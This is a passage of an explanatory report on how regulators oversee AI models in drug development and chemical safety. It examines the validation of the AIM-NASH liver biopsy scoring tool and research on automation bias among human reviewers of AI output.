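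EMA is strictest about pivotal trials, the late-stage trials that a company relies on to show that its drug works. Before anyone learns which patients received the drug, the company must freeze the model and document it in the statistical analysis plan. The model may not keep learning during the trial, and the company must consult the regulator before changing it. If the company makes unplanned changes after the data are opened, EMA treats the results as post hoc, so they cannot confirm that the drug works. Without these rules, a company could keep adjusting its model until the drug looked effective.

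For uses with a high regulatory impact, such as measuring a trial's main outcome, the company should first test the model on data generated after the data used to build it, so that developers cannot have tuned it, even by accident, to the test data. EMA also encourages companies to publish such models before the trial so that outsiders can review them.

Freezing a model has a drawback, because the patients or compounds it is used on may change. EMA is less strict about freezing in pharmacovigilance after approval, where models that classify side-effect reports may keep learning. FDA usually assesses a model's output at one point in time, but when a model stays in use for years, as in manufacturing, FDA expects the company to monitor its performance and, if necessary, retrain and retest it. Tong leaves open whether a model like DeepDILI should stay fixed or evolve with new data. Retraining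 did not generally help DeepDILI, so its record does not settle the question.

### Opaque models and human oversight

Neither FDA nor EMA bans models that nobody can explain. FDA accepts that it may be hard to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, but asks the company to describe in detail how it developed the model. According to Sidley's *European Regulator Clarifies Guidance on the Use of AI* (2024), where a full explanation is impossible, EMA may expect companies to show human oversight and to be open about what happens when the model performs badly.

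EMA is more specific about language models. Companies that use them to draft, translate or review product information must supervise them closely and make sure the text is factually correct before a regulator sees it, so human reviewers have to check facts against their source.

On 14 January 2026 the two agencies published ten joint principles for AI in drug development. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI in-drug development*, they cover human-centric design, risk-based oversight, standards, data governance, clear communication, a mix of expertise, rigorous model development and continuous monitoring. Ropes & Gray's *Black boxes, white coats and red tape* (2026) adds that companies should assess the performance of complete systems, which is consistent with FDA's advice to test the person and the model together.

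Lawyers disagree about how much weight the principles have. Crowell & Moring call traceable, fit-for-use data "mandatory prerequisites" under them, while FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* says developers "can consider" them. FDA's description is the better guide to their legal force, although older rules on clinical trials and manufacturing already require accurate and traceable data. The principles may matter more later. According to Digital Watch's *EMA and FDA set AI principles for medicine*, they are to be the basis for future guidance, and EU regulators have begun work on a guideline.

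A related international guideline, ICH M15, covers models used in drug development, explicitly including machine learning. Crowell & Moring report that regulators adopted it on 29 January 2026 and that, under it, companies should disclose the limits of a model's explainability.

Tong proposes another way to decide how much oversight a system needs, which is to ask how much of the decision the AI makes. The proposal has no official standing. Tong uses four categories and illustrates them with liver injury:

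| Category | What the AI does | Liver example | What Tong would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Finds or summarises information | Retrieves liver warnings from drug labels | Users can see where the information came from |
| Augmentative | Makes a recommendation, and a person decides | Suggests a level of concern for a drug | A clear applicability domain and scientific support |
| Autocratic | Decides within fixed rules, under human oversight | Sorts drugs into risk classes by set criteria | Reproducible, explainable and transparent decisions |
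| Autonomous | Plans and adapts its own work with little or no human involvement | Gathers new evidence and updates its verdicts | All of these, and demonstrated trustworthiness |

Tong says that regulators already use assistive and augmentative AI widely, that current work focuses on autocratic systems, and that autonomous systems are still under debate.

The categories help sort software but can mislead when used to measure risk. Tong counts QSARs as augmentative because a person makes the decision. But a toxicologist who has only the model's prediction will probably follow it, and FDA would rate the model influence as high. FDA's question about what other evidence exists is the better test of whether human oversight can change the result.

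### Early contact and unfinished guidance

EMA and FDA both want companies to consult them before relying on an AI model. EMA advises this whenever an AI system might affect the balance of a medicine's benefits and risks. FDA asks companies to bring at least the question the model will help answer, its context of use, a rating of its risk and the tests they propose, and it expects to comment on the rating and the test plan. A company that skips this step might learn only after an expensive trial that FDA considers its test data unsuitable.

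Companies can ask for a formal meeting about a particular drug or use one of several specialised programmes. A company that wants other developers to be able to rely on its tool can seek qualification, as the makers of AIM-NASH did for their software, which helps to score liver biopsies. Drug-safety departments, however, do not usually submit their procedures to FDA, so they may work through the seven steps on their own and show inspectors the records on request.

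FDA does not appear to have finalized its draft guidance by early December 2026. At a June conference, Anindita Saha of FDA's digital health centre said the agency was still working through more than 1,400 comments (Eglovitch, 2026, *DIA*). In July, Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that even the fastest guidance would probably take a year, which is "very slow" in AI. The same month, the drug centre added guidance on assuring the quality of AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical investigations to its list of planned documents (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*).

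EU regulators are preparing a set of questions and answers on AI for human and veterinary medicines. EMA expects it to contribute to guidance under the Biotech Act.

### Replacing animal tests

An AI model that predicts toxicity belongs to a wider group that regulators call new approach methodologies, or NAMs. The group also includes tests on human cells and organ chips, small devices in which living cells imitate part of an organ. FDA published draft guidance on them in March 2026, and an article in the National Law Review (2026) sets out its four considerations. A company should be able to say

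- what decision the method will support, which is its context of use
- whether the biology it represents matches the human biology relevant to that decision
- how reliable and reproducible it is, which FDA calls technical characterisation
- whether it performs well enough for its intended role, which makes it fit for purpose.

DeepDILI meets these criteria unevenly. Its biological relevance is partly good because it was trained on injuries in people, not rats. But it works from chemical structure alone and does not represent liver physiology, so a reviewer cannot check whether it includes the process by which a particular compound might do harm. Its technical characterisation is fairly strong because another US institute independently reproduced the model. Given its weak results on recent drugs, it would be hard to call it fit for the purpose of replacing an animal study of a new compound,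 but it might be fit for deciding which compounds to test first.

FDA also states that a method does not always need formal validation. In toxicology, this usually means an organised comparison, often lasting years, of results from several laboratories testing the same chemicals. A method without it may still help address a particular safety concern as part of the weight of evidence, in which reviewers consider all the data together.

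This is sensible for a cell test that a company designed to answer one question about one drug. The company would still have to test its model, because reviewers would need evidence that the method is reliable enough for its purpose. FDA's public wording has been less consistent. In a September press release, FDA (2026) said developers may use these methods when they are "adequately validated and appropriate". The two statements agree only if "adequately validated" can include testing less formal than a multi-laboratory exercise.

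The September announcement introduced a direct final rule, which an agency uses when it expects little opposition. The rule replaces references to "animal" studies in FDA's drug regulations with "nonclinical" studies, a term that covers computer models, cell tests and animal studies. Congress had already recognised non-animal methods in a 2022 law. Comments are due by 7 December 2026, and the rule is to take effect on 4 February 2027. If FDA receives significant adverse comments, it will withdraw the rule and proceed with an ordinary proposed rule that it published at the same time.

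The rule does not lower the standard of evidence or prohibit animal studies. According to the National Law Review, FDA notes that animal studies may remain important where toxicity arises from interactions between organs. Liver injury can arise this way, for example when the immune system reacts to a product the liver makes from the drug. A model trained on human cases might detect such an effect indirectly, but only if enough similar drugs had already caused it.

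FDA has also started a public database with 25 examples of non-animal methods from past reviews. The agency warns that an entry is not a general approval of the method, because the conclusion may depend on the product, the question and the other data.

### What chemical regulators accept

Chemical regulators mostly judge AI predictions under the rules they already had for QSARs. In the EU, companies must register a substance with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) if they make or import at least one tonne of it a year. EU law sets the same conditions for replacing a test with a computer prediction, whether the prediction comes from a neural network or a simple formula. The company documents the model in one standard form and the individual prediction in another, so that ECHA can see whether the substance is within the model's applicability domain.

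ECHA does not approve models in advance for this purpose. It accepts predictions much more readily for simple properties, such as how a chemical divides between octanol and water, than for complex effects such as damage to fertility. In 2020 the EU raised the minimum share of registrations that ECHA must check for compliance from 5 to 20 per cent, but many predictions may still enter the system without the agency looking at them. The company that submits a prediction remains responsible for it.

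In the United States, the EPA still often makes its own predictions about new industrial chemicals. A 2016 reform of the chemicals law required the agency to decide on each new chemical before manufacture begins, and to reduce animal testing where practicable and scientifically justified. If the agency has too little information to judge the risk, it can restrict the chemical or order tests.

In 2015 the EPA announced that companies screening chemicals for effects on the hormone oestrogen could use a computer model instead of three existing laboratory tests, one of which measures growth of the uterus in rats. Because the model combines the results of 18 automated cell and biochemical tests of the chemical itself, its predictions are stronger evidence than scores calculated from chemical structure alone. However, the model covers only one biological process.

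The table compares the main rules and guidance on medicines and chemicals.

| Rules or guidance | What triggers more checking | Who checks | What the company files | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI, 2025 | High model influence or serious consequences | The company tests the model, and FDA comments, reviews and inspects | A plan and report, or it keeps the report for inspectors | None, but the laws on drug safety and effectiveness apply |
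| EMA reflection paper, 2024 | High patient risk or high regulatory impact | The company, then EMA, national authorities and inspectors | A frozen model in the analysis plan for pivotal trials; code details, logs and training data on request | Advice, alongside binding EU medicines law |
| Joint EMA–FDA principles, 2026 | Higher risk in the context of use | The company and each agency under its own rules | No separate document | None |
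| FDA draft on non-animal methods, 2026 | The decision the method will support | The company, then FDA reviewers | Evidence of reliability, biological relevance and fitness for purpose | None |
| EU chemicals law | Use of a prediction instead of a test | The company, with ECHA checking a share of files | Forms on the model and on each prediction | Binding |
| US law on new chemicals | Signs of risk, or too little information | EPA staff, often with their own models | A notice with the available data, and tests if the EPA orders them | Binding |

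### Criticism and replies

Industry groups broadly accepted FDA's risk-based approach but wanted more certainty about how it would work, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA’s AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance*. PhRMA, which represents large drug companies, asked FDA to define "model" and to explain how it would assess systems that combine several models. The Critical Path Institute, a non-profit that works on drug-development methods, asked how the framework would apply to generative AI. These questions are reasonable because an AI agent may call several models and choose different steps each time, so it is hard to say exactly what the company should freeze and test.

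The biotechnology association BIO wanted FDA to state that companies need not submit a plan or report for models with little or no risk. FDA already suggests that it may request minimal information about low-risk models. A complete exemption would save paperwork, but companies make the first risk rating, and FDA could not easily notice a wrong rating if it received nothing. The FAA had a similar problem with the 737 MAX.

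BIO also pointed out that companies often rent models from vendors and cannot see the training data or the full design. It asked FDA to find a way to get this information while protecting trade secrets. FDA already has a similar arrangement for drug ingredients, in which a supplier can send confidential manufacturing details directly to the agency and the drug company can refer to them without seeing them. EMA holds the company responsible for every model it uses, so a company that cannot get adequate information from a vendor would have to test the model itself, find other evidence or choose a different supplier.

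Fakhouri makes nearly the opposite complaint in *A former AI regulator, now in industry* (Trang, 2026). Fakhouri says FDA meant the draft to be flexible, but companies are reading it as conservatively as they can because they fear inspections. One large drug company used the chatbot Claude to translate code from one programming language to another. It then tried to follow FDA's 2002 guidance, under which companies would have kept screenshots of every click to show that software behaves the same way each time. Fakhouri called this "insane" for a tool whose output varies.

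The company could probably get better assurance with less effort by running the old and new programs on the same data, including unusual cases, and comparing the results. This would independently verify the particular translation, whether or not Claude would write the same code again. Fakhouri wants FDA to publish more worked examples of what it expects, which would help here.

European guidance has had a warmer reception, at least from one large company. RAPS's *Experts discuss regulatory approaches for AI and current industry practices* quotes a Novartis policy director as saying that industry supports EMA's paper because it reflects what companies already do. This suggests that companies can follow the paper, but it is little evidence of whether current practice is good enough.

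The main worry for patients is that these documents leave too much to the company, which proposes the model risk, chooses the test data, runs the tests and may keep the report in its own files. FDA would presumably reply that it can comment on the plan, inspect the records and refuse to rely on the result, but that protects patients only if FDA has enough skilled staff. Fakhouri says that job cuts in 2025 eliminated the Office of New Drugs' policy office, which had helped make sure that staff knew about and applied new guidance. Fakhouri also expects inexperienced reviewers to be more cautious, which could mean unnecessary demands on harmless uses of AI as well as missed problems in risky ones.

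The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy raised the concern that a model can also harm patients by corrupting the evidence for a decision, whereas FDA's examples deal with direct harm, such as a reaction at home. If a model fills in missing trial results and makes an ineffective drug look useful, the trial's participants may be unharmed, but many patients may later take the drug instead of a better one. EMA's separate category of high regulatory impact covers this case more clearly. Duke-Margolis also asked FDA to clarify how a drug's label should tell doctors and patients that AI was used in its trials.

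## What happened when regulators first accepted an AI measurement tool?

AIM-NASH, software that scores liver biopsies in drug trials, was the first AI tool FDA qualified for drug development. FDA (2025) announced the decision on 8 December 2025, and EMA's committee on human medicines had qualified the same tool that February. The tool's maker, PathAI, first met FDA about it in January 2020, almost six years before FDA's decision (PathAI, *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response*, 2023).

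The tool, which PathAI now calls AIM-MASH, is for trials in MASH, a severe fatty liver disease that doctors called NASH until 2023. Fat builds up in the liver, which becomes inflamed and scarred, and some patients develop cirrhosis or liver cancer. This can take many years, so trials compare small samples of liver tissue from before and after treatment. FDA treats an improvement under the microscope as a likely sign that patients will benefit, and can approve a drug on that basis before long-term results are available. A scoring error might therefore help an ineffective drug reach the market even if it harms nobody in the trial. Duke-Margolis was concerned about this kind of harm.

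### Scoring a liver by eye

A pathologist examines two slides from each biopsy, one stained to show the cells and one to show scar tissue, and scores four features. Steatosis (the amount of fat) and lobular inflammation (clusters of immune cells) each run from 0 to 3, and ballooning (the swelling of damaged liver cells) runs from 0 to 2. Fibrosis, or scarring, runs from 0 (none) to 4 (cirrhosis).

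Trials commonly recruit patients whose first three scores total at least 4, with at least 1 for each feature. A patient may count as a success if fibrosis falls by one stage and the other scores do not get worse, or if ballooning disappears and inflammation falls to 0 or 1 without more fibrosis.

Pathologists often disagree about these scores. In PathAI's tests, two unaided pathologists gave a slide the same score 70 per cent of the time for steatosis, 62 per cent for fibrosis, 56 per cent for ballooning and 45 per cent for inflammation. Scoring errors can hide a drug's real effect. Suppose 40 per cent of patients improve on a drug and 20 per cent on a placebo, but pathologists misclassify one in five of the patients who improved and one in five of those who didn't. The measured rates are then 44 and 32 per cent, so the difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12.

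The usual remedy is a panel, in which two pathologists score every biopsy and a third settles disagreements. This takes time and money, and two panels can still disagree.

### How AIM-NASH produces a score

EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes how PathAI built the tool in two stages. In the first, 76 pathologists made 116,346 annotations marking features on thousands of slide images. PathAI used these annotations to train neural networks to label each pixel of a new image with a category such as fat, inflammation, scar, or an artefact like a fold in the tissue.

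In the second stage, a different type of network learned to turn the map of labelled features into the four scores. Its training examples came from ten pathologists with different scoring habits, so one might see ballooning where another did not. The network estimated each pathologist's bias during training, and those biases are left out when it scores a new slide. The resulting score should be close to what a typical member of the group would give.

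The pathologist sees the tool's four scores and can switch on coloured overlays that partly explain them by showing where the tool found each feature. In a separate test, five of the six overlays met PathAI's target for not missing features. The ballooning overlay narrowly missed it because one of the three pathologists judging it found ballooned cells that neither the other two nor the tool had identified.

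EMA's agreed context of use covers phase 2 and phase 3 trials of MASH drugs, for choosing patients and measuring results. One central pathologist, instead of a panel, confirms that the slide is good enough to score and looks for anything else of note. The pathologist then accepts or rejects each of the tool's scores. The laboratory must scan the slides with an Aperio AT2 scanner.

In the workflow that EMA reviewed, the pathologist has limited freedom to reject the tool's score. If the pathologist's own score differs from the tool's by one point, the tool's score stands. If they differ by two points, the slide goes to another pathologist, and the two try to agree on a score. *Analytical and Clinical Validation of AIM-NASH* (Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues) explains that reviewers in the validation study could record a smaller disagreement but could not change the score because of it. The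 later journal version, *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues, 2025), presents this limit as a deliberate way to standardise scores and reduce individual bias. EMA accepted the workflow, though it leaves the steps after a rejection to each trial's protocol. FDA's announcement mentions accepting or rejecting scores but gives no threshold for rejection.

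### Weighted kappa

The validation study measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for luck and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. PathAI used the linear version, in which a two-point difference counts twice as much as a one-point difference:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed difference ÷ average difference expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. To find the difference expected by chance, statisticians keep the number of times each reader gave each score but pair the scores at random.

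Suppose two pathologists grade ballooning on the same 100 slides, and each gives 20 slides a 0, 40 a 1 and 40 a 2. Pairing their grades at random would produce an average difference of 0.80 points. If they agree on 70 slides, differ by one point on 28 and differ by two points on 2, the observed average difference is (28 + 4) ÷ 100, or 0.32. Kappa is 1 − 0.32/0.80 = 0.60.

Now suppose they grade inflammation, and each gives 60 slides a 1 and 40 a 2. The average difference expected by chance is only 0.48 points. If they agree on 72 slides and differ by one point on the other 28, kappa is 1 − 0.28/0.48 = 0.42. They agree slightly more often than before, but kappa is lower because more agreement is expected by chance. Kappa is therefore best for comparing readers on the same feature and slides. A lower kappa for inflammation than for fibrosis does not show how much harder inflammation is to score.

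### What the validation found

PathAI collected 1,501 biopsies from three completed trials. A panel of expert pathologists, working in the usual way, supplied the reference scores. Eight other pathologists scored the biopsies unaided, with at least three reading each one. Six expert pathologists scored the biopsies with the tool, producing one final score for each. PathAI also compared the tool's own scores with the panel's. Each comparison included about 1,430 to 1,480 biopsies with usable scores.

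| Feature | Unaided pathologist | Tool plus pathologist | Tool alone | Change from adding the pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 | +0.002 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 | +0.003 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 | +0.001 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 | +0.017 |

The figures are weighted kappas, which measure agreement with the expert panel. PathAI had to show that aided pathologists scored no more than 0.1 below unaided ones, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Aided pathologists met this target for every feature and did clearly better for inflammation and ballooning, the two on which pathologists disagree most. The tool made almost no difference for steatosis and fibrosis.

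These results compare the tool with the average individual pathologist, but in a trial it would replace a panel. EMA therefore considered the tool's agreement with the panel more relevant. Pulaski and colleagues also measured how well one aided pathologist and a second panel each agreed with the first panel, taking the median score when a panel's readers differed. The second panel agreed better with the first on steatosis (0.75 against 0.68) and fibrosis (0.72 against 0.65). The two were about equal on inflammation (0.44 against 0.42), and the aided pathologist did slightly better on ballooning (0.56 against 0.53).

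In its press release, PathAI (2025) calls the tool "as accurate as a consensus of pathologists". The aided scores stayed within the 0.1 margin, but only narrowly for fibrosis. FDA says more modestly that aided pathologists agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did, which fits the data better.

### How much the reviewer added

The pathologist's review hardly changed the measured accuracy. The largest gain, for fibrosis, was small enough to be due to chance. The figure with review also covers 23 fewer slides, so part of the gain may come from leaving out slides that were hard to score.

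The two-point rule explains much of this. EMA reports two-stage disagreements with the tool in 0.27 per cent of cases for steatosis and 1.83 per cent for fibrosis. Reviewers could therefore change fewer than one score in fifty, which gave them little opportunity to improve or worsen the results.

One-stage disagreements were much more common, at 15 to 22 per cent of cases depending on the feature. EMA does not say who disagreed with the tool, but it was probably the reviewing pathologists. The tool matched the expert panel's fibrosis stage in only 63.5 per cent of cases, so it disagreed with the panel more often than these figures show. In the one-stage disagreements, then, the reviewer would have given a score one point higher or lower, and the tool's score stood.

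A single stage of fibrosis can decide whether a patient counts as a success. If the tool puts a patient at stage 3 before treatment and stage 2 afterwards, the trial records an improvement even if the reviewer thinks both biopsies show stage 3.

There is still a good argument for the rule. Pathologists often change their own scores by one point when they see a slide again, so letting them adjust every score would bring back some of the variation that the tool is meant to remove. This could be settled by counting the reviewers' one-point corrections and checking whether they move the scores closer to an independent panel's. If they do, the rule excludes useful expertise.

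### Better reading or a shared answer?

PathAI also asked several pathologists to use the tool on the same slides, 79 for steatosis, inflammation and ballooning and 74 for fibrosis. They agreed almost perfectly. With the tool, kappas between pairs of pathologists ranged from 0.906 to 1 for fibrosis and were all 1 for inflammation. Without it, they ranged from 0.091 to 0.735 for fibrosis and from −0.047 to 0.466 for inflammation. A negative kappa means that a pair agreed less often than chance would predict.

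If the tool had made everyone a better reader, their scores should also have moved closer to the panel's. For inflammation and ballooning they did, but they came no closer than the tool's own scores. For fibrosis, aided readers agreed almost perfectly with one another but had a kappa of only 0.653 with the panel, so they were mostly repeating the same errors. The two-point rule would produce this pattern even if every reader thought independently, because they all started from the same score and could rarely change it.

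It is harder to tell whether seeing the score also influenced the reviewers' judgement, an effect known as anchoring. They sometimes disagreed with the tool by one stage, so they did not simply accept every score. But they matched the tool's fibrosis stage in at least 76 per cent of cases, while the panel, which worked without the tool, matched it in 63.5 per cent. This gap suggests some anchoring, though the comparison is indirect. Many slides are borderline, and a reviewer who accepts the tool's stage on one has not necessarily made a mistake. A better test would have the same pathologists score each slide before seeing the tool's score. Experiments in other fields have tested anchoring more directly.

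Consistency still has some value in a trial, even when readers agree because they were given the same answer. If one method scores every biopsy in the same way, differences between readers cannot blur the comparison between drug and placebo. But every reader then shares the method's mistakes, whereas the errors of readers working independently partly cancel out.

### Why regulators still required a pathologist

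The kappas cover only slides that received a score, so they don't measure the benefit of a reviewer rejecting a slide that should not be scored. PathAI told EMA that the tool always returns a score if there is tissue on the slide, although it gave none for seven blurred images in the clinical validation. The aided pathologists declined to score up to 4 per cent of slides. In a live trial, they could also ask the laboratory to stain or scan a slide again, which was impossible in a study of old biopsies.

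A pathologist may also notice something the tool does not score, such as signs of another liver disease that should exclude the patient. PathAI listed several situations its developers had not covered, including unfamiliar stains, unknown artefacts and biopsies broken into many pieces. EMA considered these gaps fairly unimportant because a qualified pathologist would always be involved. That reasoning is sound for a blurred slide, which any pathologist can recognise. It is less reassuring for an unfamiliar stain that shifts the tool's fibrosis scores by one stage, because the reviewer could record the disagreement but not correct the score.

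FDA's announcement also describes pathologists as "fully responsible for final interpretation". Under the two-point rule, a pathologist can therefore be responsible for a score they would have set one stage higher or lower.

### Where the evidence is weak

Few of the biopsies came from people with mild disease. In the clinical validation, 0.9 per cent had no fibrosis and 0.8 per cent had no inflammation. PathAI replied that trials mostly recruit patients with more advanced disease, so the sample resembled the people on whom companies would use the tool. EMA accepted this in part, but said more biopsies from people screened out of trials would have helped.

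The results for mild fibrosis were also weaker. When separating stages 0 and 1 from higher stages, aided pathologists agreed with the panel at a kappa of 0.497, compared with 0.539 for unaided ones, and the uncertainty around that difference extended beyond the 0.1 margin. This could matter at the end of a trial as well as the start, because a drug that works well should move some patients into stage 0 or 1.

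The tool also puts too many people in fibrosis stages 2 and 3, the stages that many MASH trials recruit. Pathologists using the tool correctly identified 9.3 percentage points more of the patients whom the panel put in those stages than unaided pathologists did, but correctly excluded 8.6 points fewer of the rest. If a company screened 1,000 people, half of them in stages 2 and 3, it would find about 47 more eligible patients with the tool and wrongly admit about 43 more ineligible ones. EMA examined the effect on response rates in two trials and found no important difference, but considered it debatable whether the pattern was due to chance or a systematic fault.

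The tool was judged against a panel of pathologists, and another panel would have given somewhat different answers. PathAI funded the study and chose the pathologists partly for their earlier work for the company. All the validation data came from the United States, and EMA recommended including pathologists from other regions in any future validation. None of this shows that the scores were biased, but a panel recruited by someone else would be a stronger test. Comparing the tool with a panel also cannot show that the tool is more accurate than the panel.

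Checking the tool's scores against whether patients later got worse would be a more independent test. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, a study of the tool's development, found that a finer, continuous version of the scores predicted which patients with stage 3 or 4 fibrosis would get worse. This is encouraging but is not direct evidence for the whole-number scores that the regulators qualified.

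### FALCON 1

PathAI also used the tool, without a pathologist, to rescore biopsies from several finished trials. One was FALCON 1, a phase 2 trial of the drug pegbelfermin in patients with stage 3 fibrosis. The trial's pathologist had seen signs of an effect, but the difference between the drug and the placebo was statistically significant only with the tool's scores.

The tool may have removed noise that had hidden a real benefit, or the result may have been luck. The rescoring cannot show which, because nobody knows whether the drug truly worked. The tool was also less reliable than usual on biopsies from this trial, FALCON 1, since in an earlier part of the validation it did worse on steatosis than unaided pathologists by more than 0.1.

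The other trials give some reassurance that the tool does not simply favour the drug. In a phase 2 trial of semaglutide, the tool's scores made the link between dose and response clearer but reduced the apparent effect of the lower doses. In a phase 3 trial of resmetirom, both methods found a clear benefit, and the tool gave somewhat lower response rates for both the drug and the placebo. EMA concluded that the changes went in both directions and saw no sign of systematic bias. It noted that the resmetirom rescoring covered only about 780 of the 966 patients, and that nobody had explained how they were selected.

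Even with an unbiased tool, a company that could choose its scoring method after seeing the results would have an extra chance of finding a statistically significant effect for a useless drug, just as if it could choose its outcome. A company therefore needs to name its method in the trial's plan. EMA also advises companies to check whether the drug's effect changes when they use the tool's scores for the slides that pathologists rejected.

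### What qualification covers

A drug company can now use AIM-NASH in a MASH trial without sending FDA the validation evidence again, according to PathAI. Reviewers will still examine the trial itself. The qualification does not cover diagnosing patients in ordinary care, and EMA's does not cover using the tool to assess progression to cirrhosis as a trial's final outcome.

EMA's ruling applies only to the locked version of the tool. If the software kept learning during a trial, a patient's second biopsy might get a different score from the first because the software had changed. Running the locked tool five times on the same images gave identical scores, but new scans of the same slides can change them. When technicians rescanned slides on the same machine on different days, 93 to 96 per cent of scores matched, depending on the feature. Across three laboratories, the figure was 85 to 91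 per cent, and only ballooning was clearly above PathAI's 85 per cent target. These figures are well above the agreement between unaided pathologists, but the remaining variation is a good reason to tie the qualification to one scanner and to standardise laboratory work.

PathAI had already changed the software several times during development and validation, and classified each change as low risk. It defines a major change as one that affects safety or effectiveness, such as new equipment or a new context of use. EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification, so it wants every change documented in the application for each drug whose trials used the tool. If major changes accumulate, it suggests qualifying the tool again so that the reviewers of one drug don't have to assess all the new data. This approach protects against unnoticed changes but gives PathAI a reason to put off improvements,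 including better training on mild disease.

A locked tool can still become less accurate as the slides it scores change. Laboratories may use different stains, and a new kind of drug may alter liver tissue in ways that were absent from the training slides. EMA warns that there is no established method for managing this. PathAI plans to track how often reviewers disagree with the tool by one or two points and to investigate large shifts. But if reviewers come to trust the tool more, the disagreement rate could fall while the tool's errors increase. PathAI also plans to compare a sample of scores with those of an expert panel, which could reveal these errors even if reviewers had stopped noticing them.

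## Do human reviewers catch the errors of AI systems?

People who review AI output catch some errors and miss many others. They do worst when checking an answer is almost as hard as working it out. The AIM-NASH validation could show little about how well reviewers catch errors, because its pathologists could seldom change a score. Researchers have learned more from experiments in which reviewers could freely overrule the AI and the researchers knew when it was wrong.

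Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong output, which is an error of commission, or to miss something the machine failed to flag, which is an error of omission. A toxicologist makes an error of commission by signing off on an AI system's conclusion of "no liver concern" when the cell tests show damage. If a language model's draft safety summary leaves out two patients with raised liver enzymes, a reviewer who checks every sentence of the summary but never opens the patient records makes an error of omission.

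Psychologists first described automation bias in aircraft cockpits, and medical researchers later found it in hospitals. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which faulty decision software made a wrong clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely.

### When the machine is wrong

In the best-known experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the researchers had chosen but attributed to a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

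A smaller experiment tested errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. The set included cancers that the software had failed to mark. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews both experiments. The table also includes treatment decisions from *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) and autism diagnoses from *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*.

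| Task | Reviewers | Correct when the AI was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% | 79.7% when the AI was right |
| Grading mammograms | Moderately experienced radiologists | 24.8% | 81.3% when the AI was right |
| Grading mammograms | Very experienced radiologists | 45.5% | 82.3% when the AI was right |
| Finding cancers the AI missed | Breast-screening readers | 39% | 71% without AI |
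| Deciding on treatment | Physicians and other clinicians | 50% | 62% without AI |
| Diagnosing autism | Clinicians | 40.0% | 62.5% when the AI was right |

The mammogram-grading and autism figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so they combine the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. Comparisons with unaided work isolate the harm better. Relative to unaided work, performance was 12 percentage points lower with wrong advice in the treatment decisions and 32 points lower with missing prompts in the search for cancers.

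Sánchez warns against applying the mammogram-grading figures to ordinary practice, because real products are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40 and no patient's care depended on the answers in the study. But rare errors may be harder to spot. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for a target object. Participants missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer who has seen a model get 200 predictions right may check the next one less carefully.

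People also follow bad advice from other people. When Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, accuracy suffered about equally, so replacing the AI with a human expert would not remove the problem. Radiologists' trouble with machine prompts also predates modern AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports earlier findings that wrong prompts from computer-aided detection software made readers miss cancers they had identified correctly without it.

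### Pathologists and real models

Rosbach's team used a working model instead of invented suggestions. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with the model's predictions. The model was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. One common kind of DNA sequencing requires about 25 per cent tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it put the image on the correct side of that threshold.

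The model improved the experts' estimates on average. However, in 38 of the 560 aided judgements (7 per cent), an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong after seeing a wrong prediction. The 560 judgements include every case in which the model was right, so the rate must be higher among cases where the model could mislead someone. But some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two estimates made weeks apart.

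The researchers also looked for anchoring. A common measure of it is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 20 per cent, the model predicts 40 and the expert settles on 30, the expert has moved halfway towards the model's prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. People typically move about 30 per cent of the way towards advice. In the pathology experiment, the model's prediction influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Giving advice half the weight is sensible when the adviser is independent and about as accurate as the person receiving it. It is less sensible when the adviser is a model that does badly on half the images, unless the expert can tell which half.

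Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight French pathologists review 115 slides of larynx tissue with and without a model's diagnosis. The model missed six of the 39 invasive cancers. All eight pathologists reviewed those six cases with the model's diagnosis, and they caught its error in 29 of the 48 readings (60 per cent). In five of the 19 readings where they missed it, the pathologist had recognised the cancer when working without the model.

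Even so, the pathologists did better with the model than without it. They missed the cancer in 35 of 312 readings with its help and in about 54 without it, so the model prevented far more misses than it caused. They also classified invasive cancers more accurately than the model did alone. Advocates of human review hope for this result, and it probably happened because a pathologist who doubts the model can look at the slide again.

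The screen showed a low confidence score for all six missed cancers. The less experienced pathologists followed the model anyway, while specialists who got the diagnosis wrong tended to make less serious mistakes.

### Checking a language model

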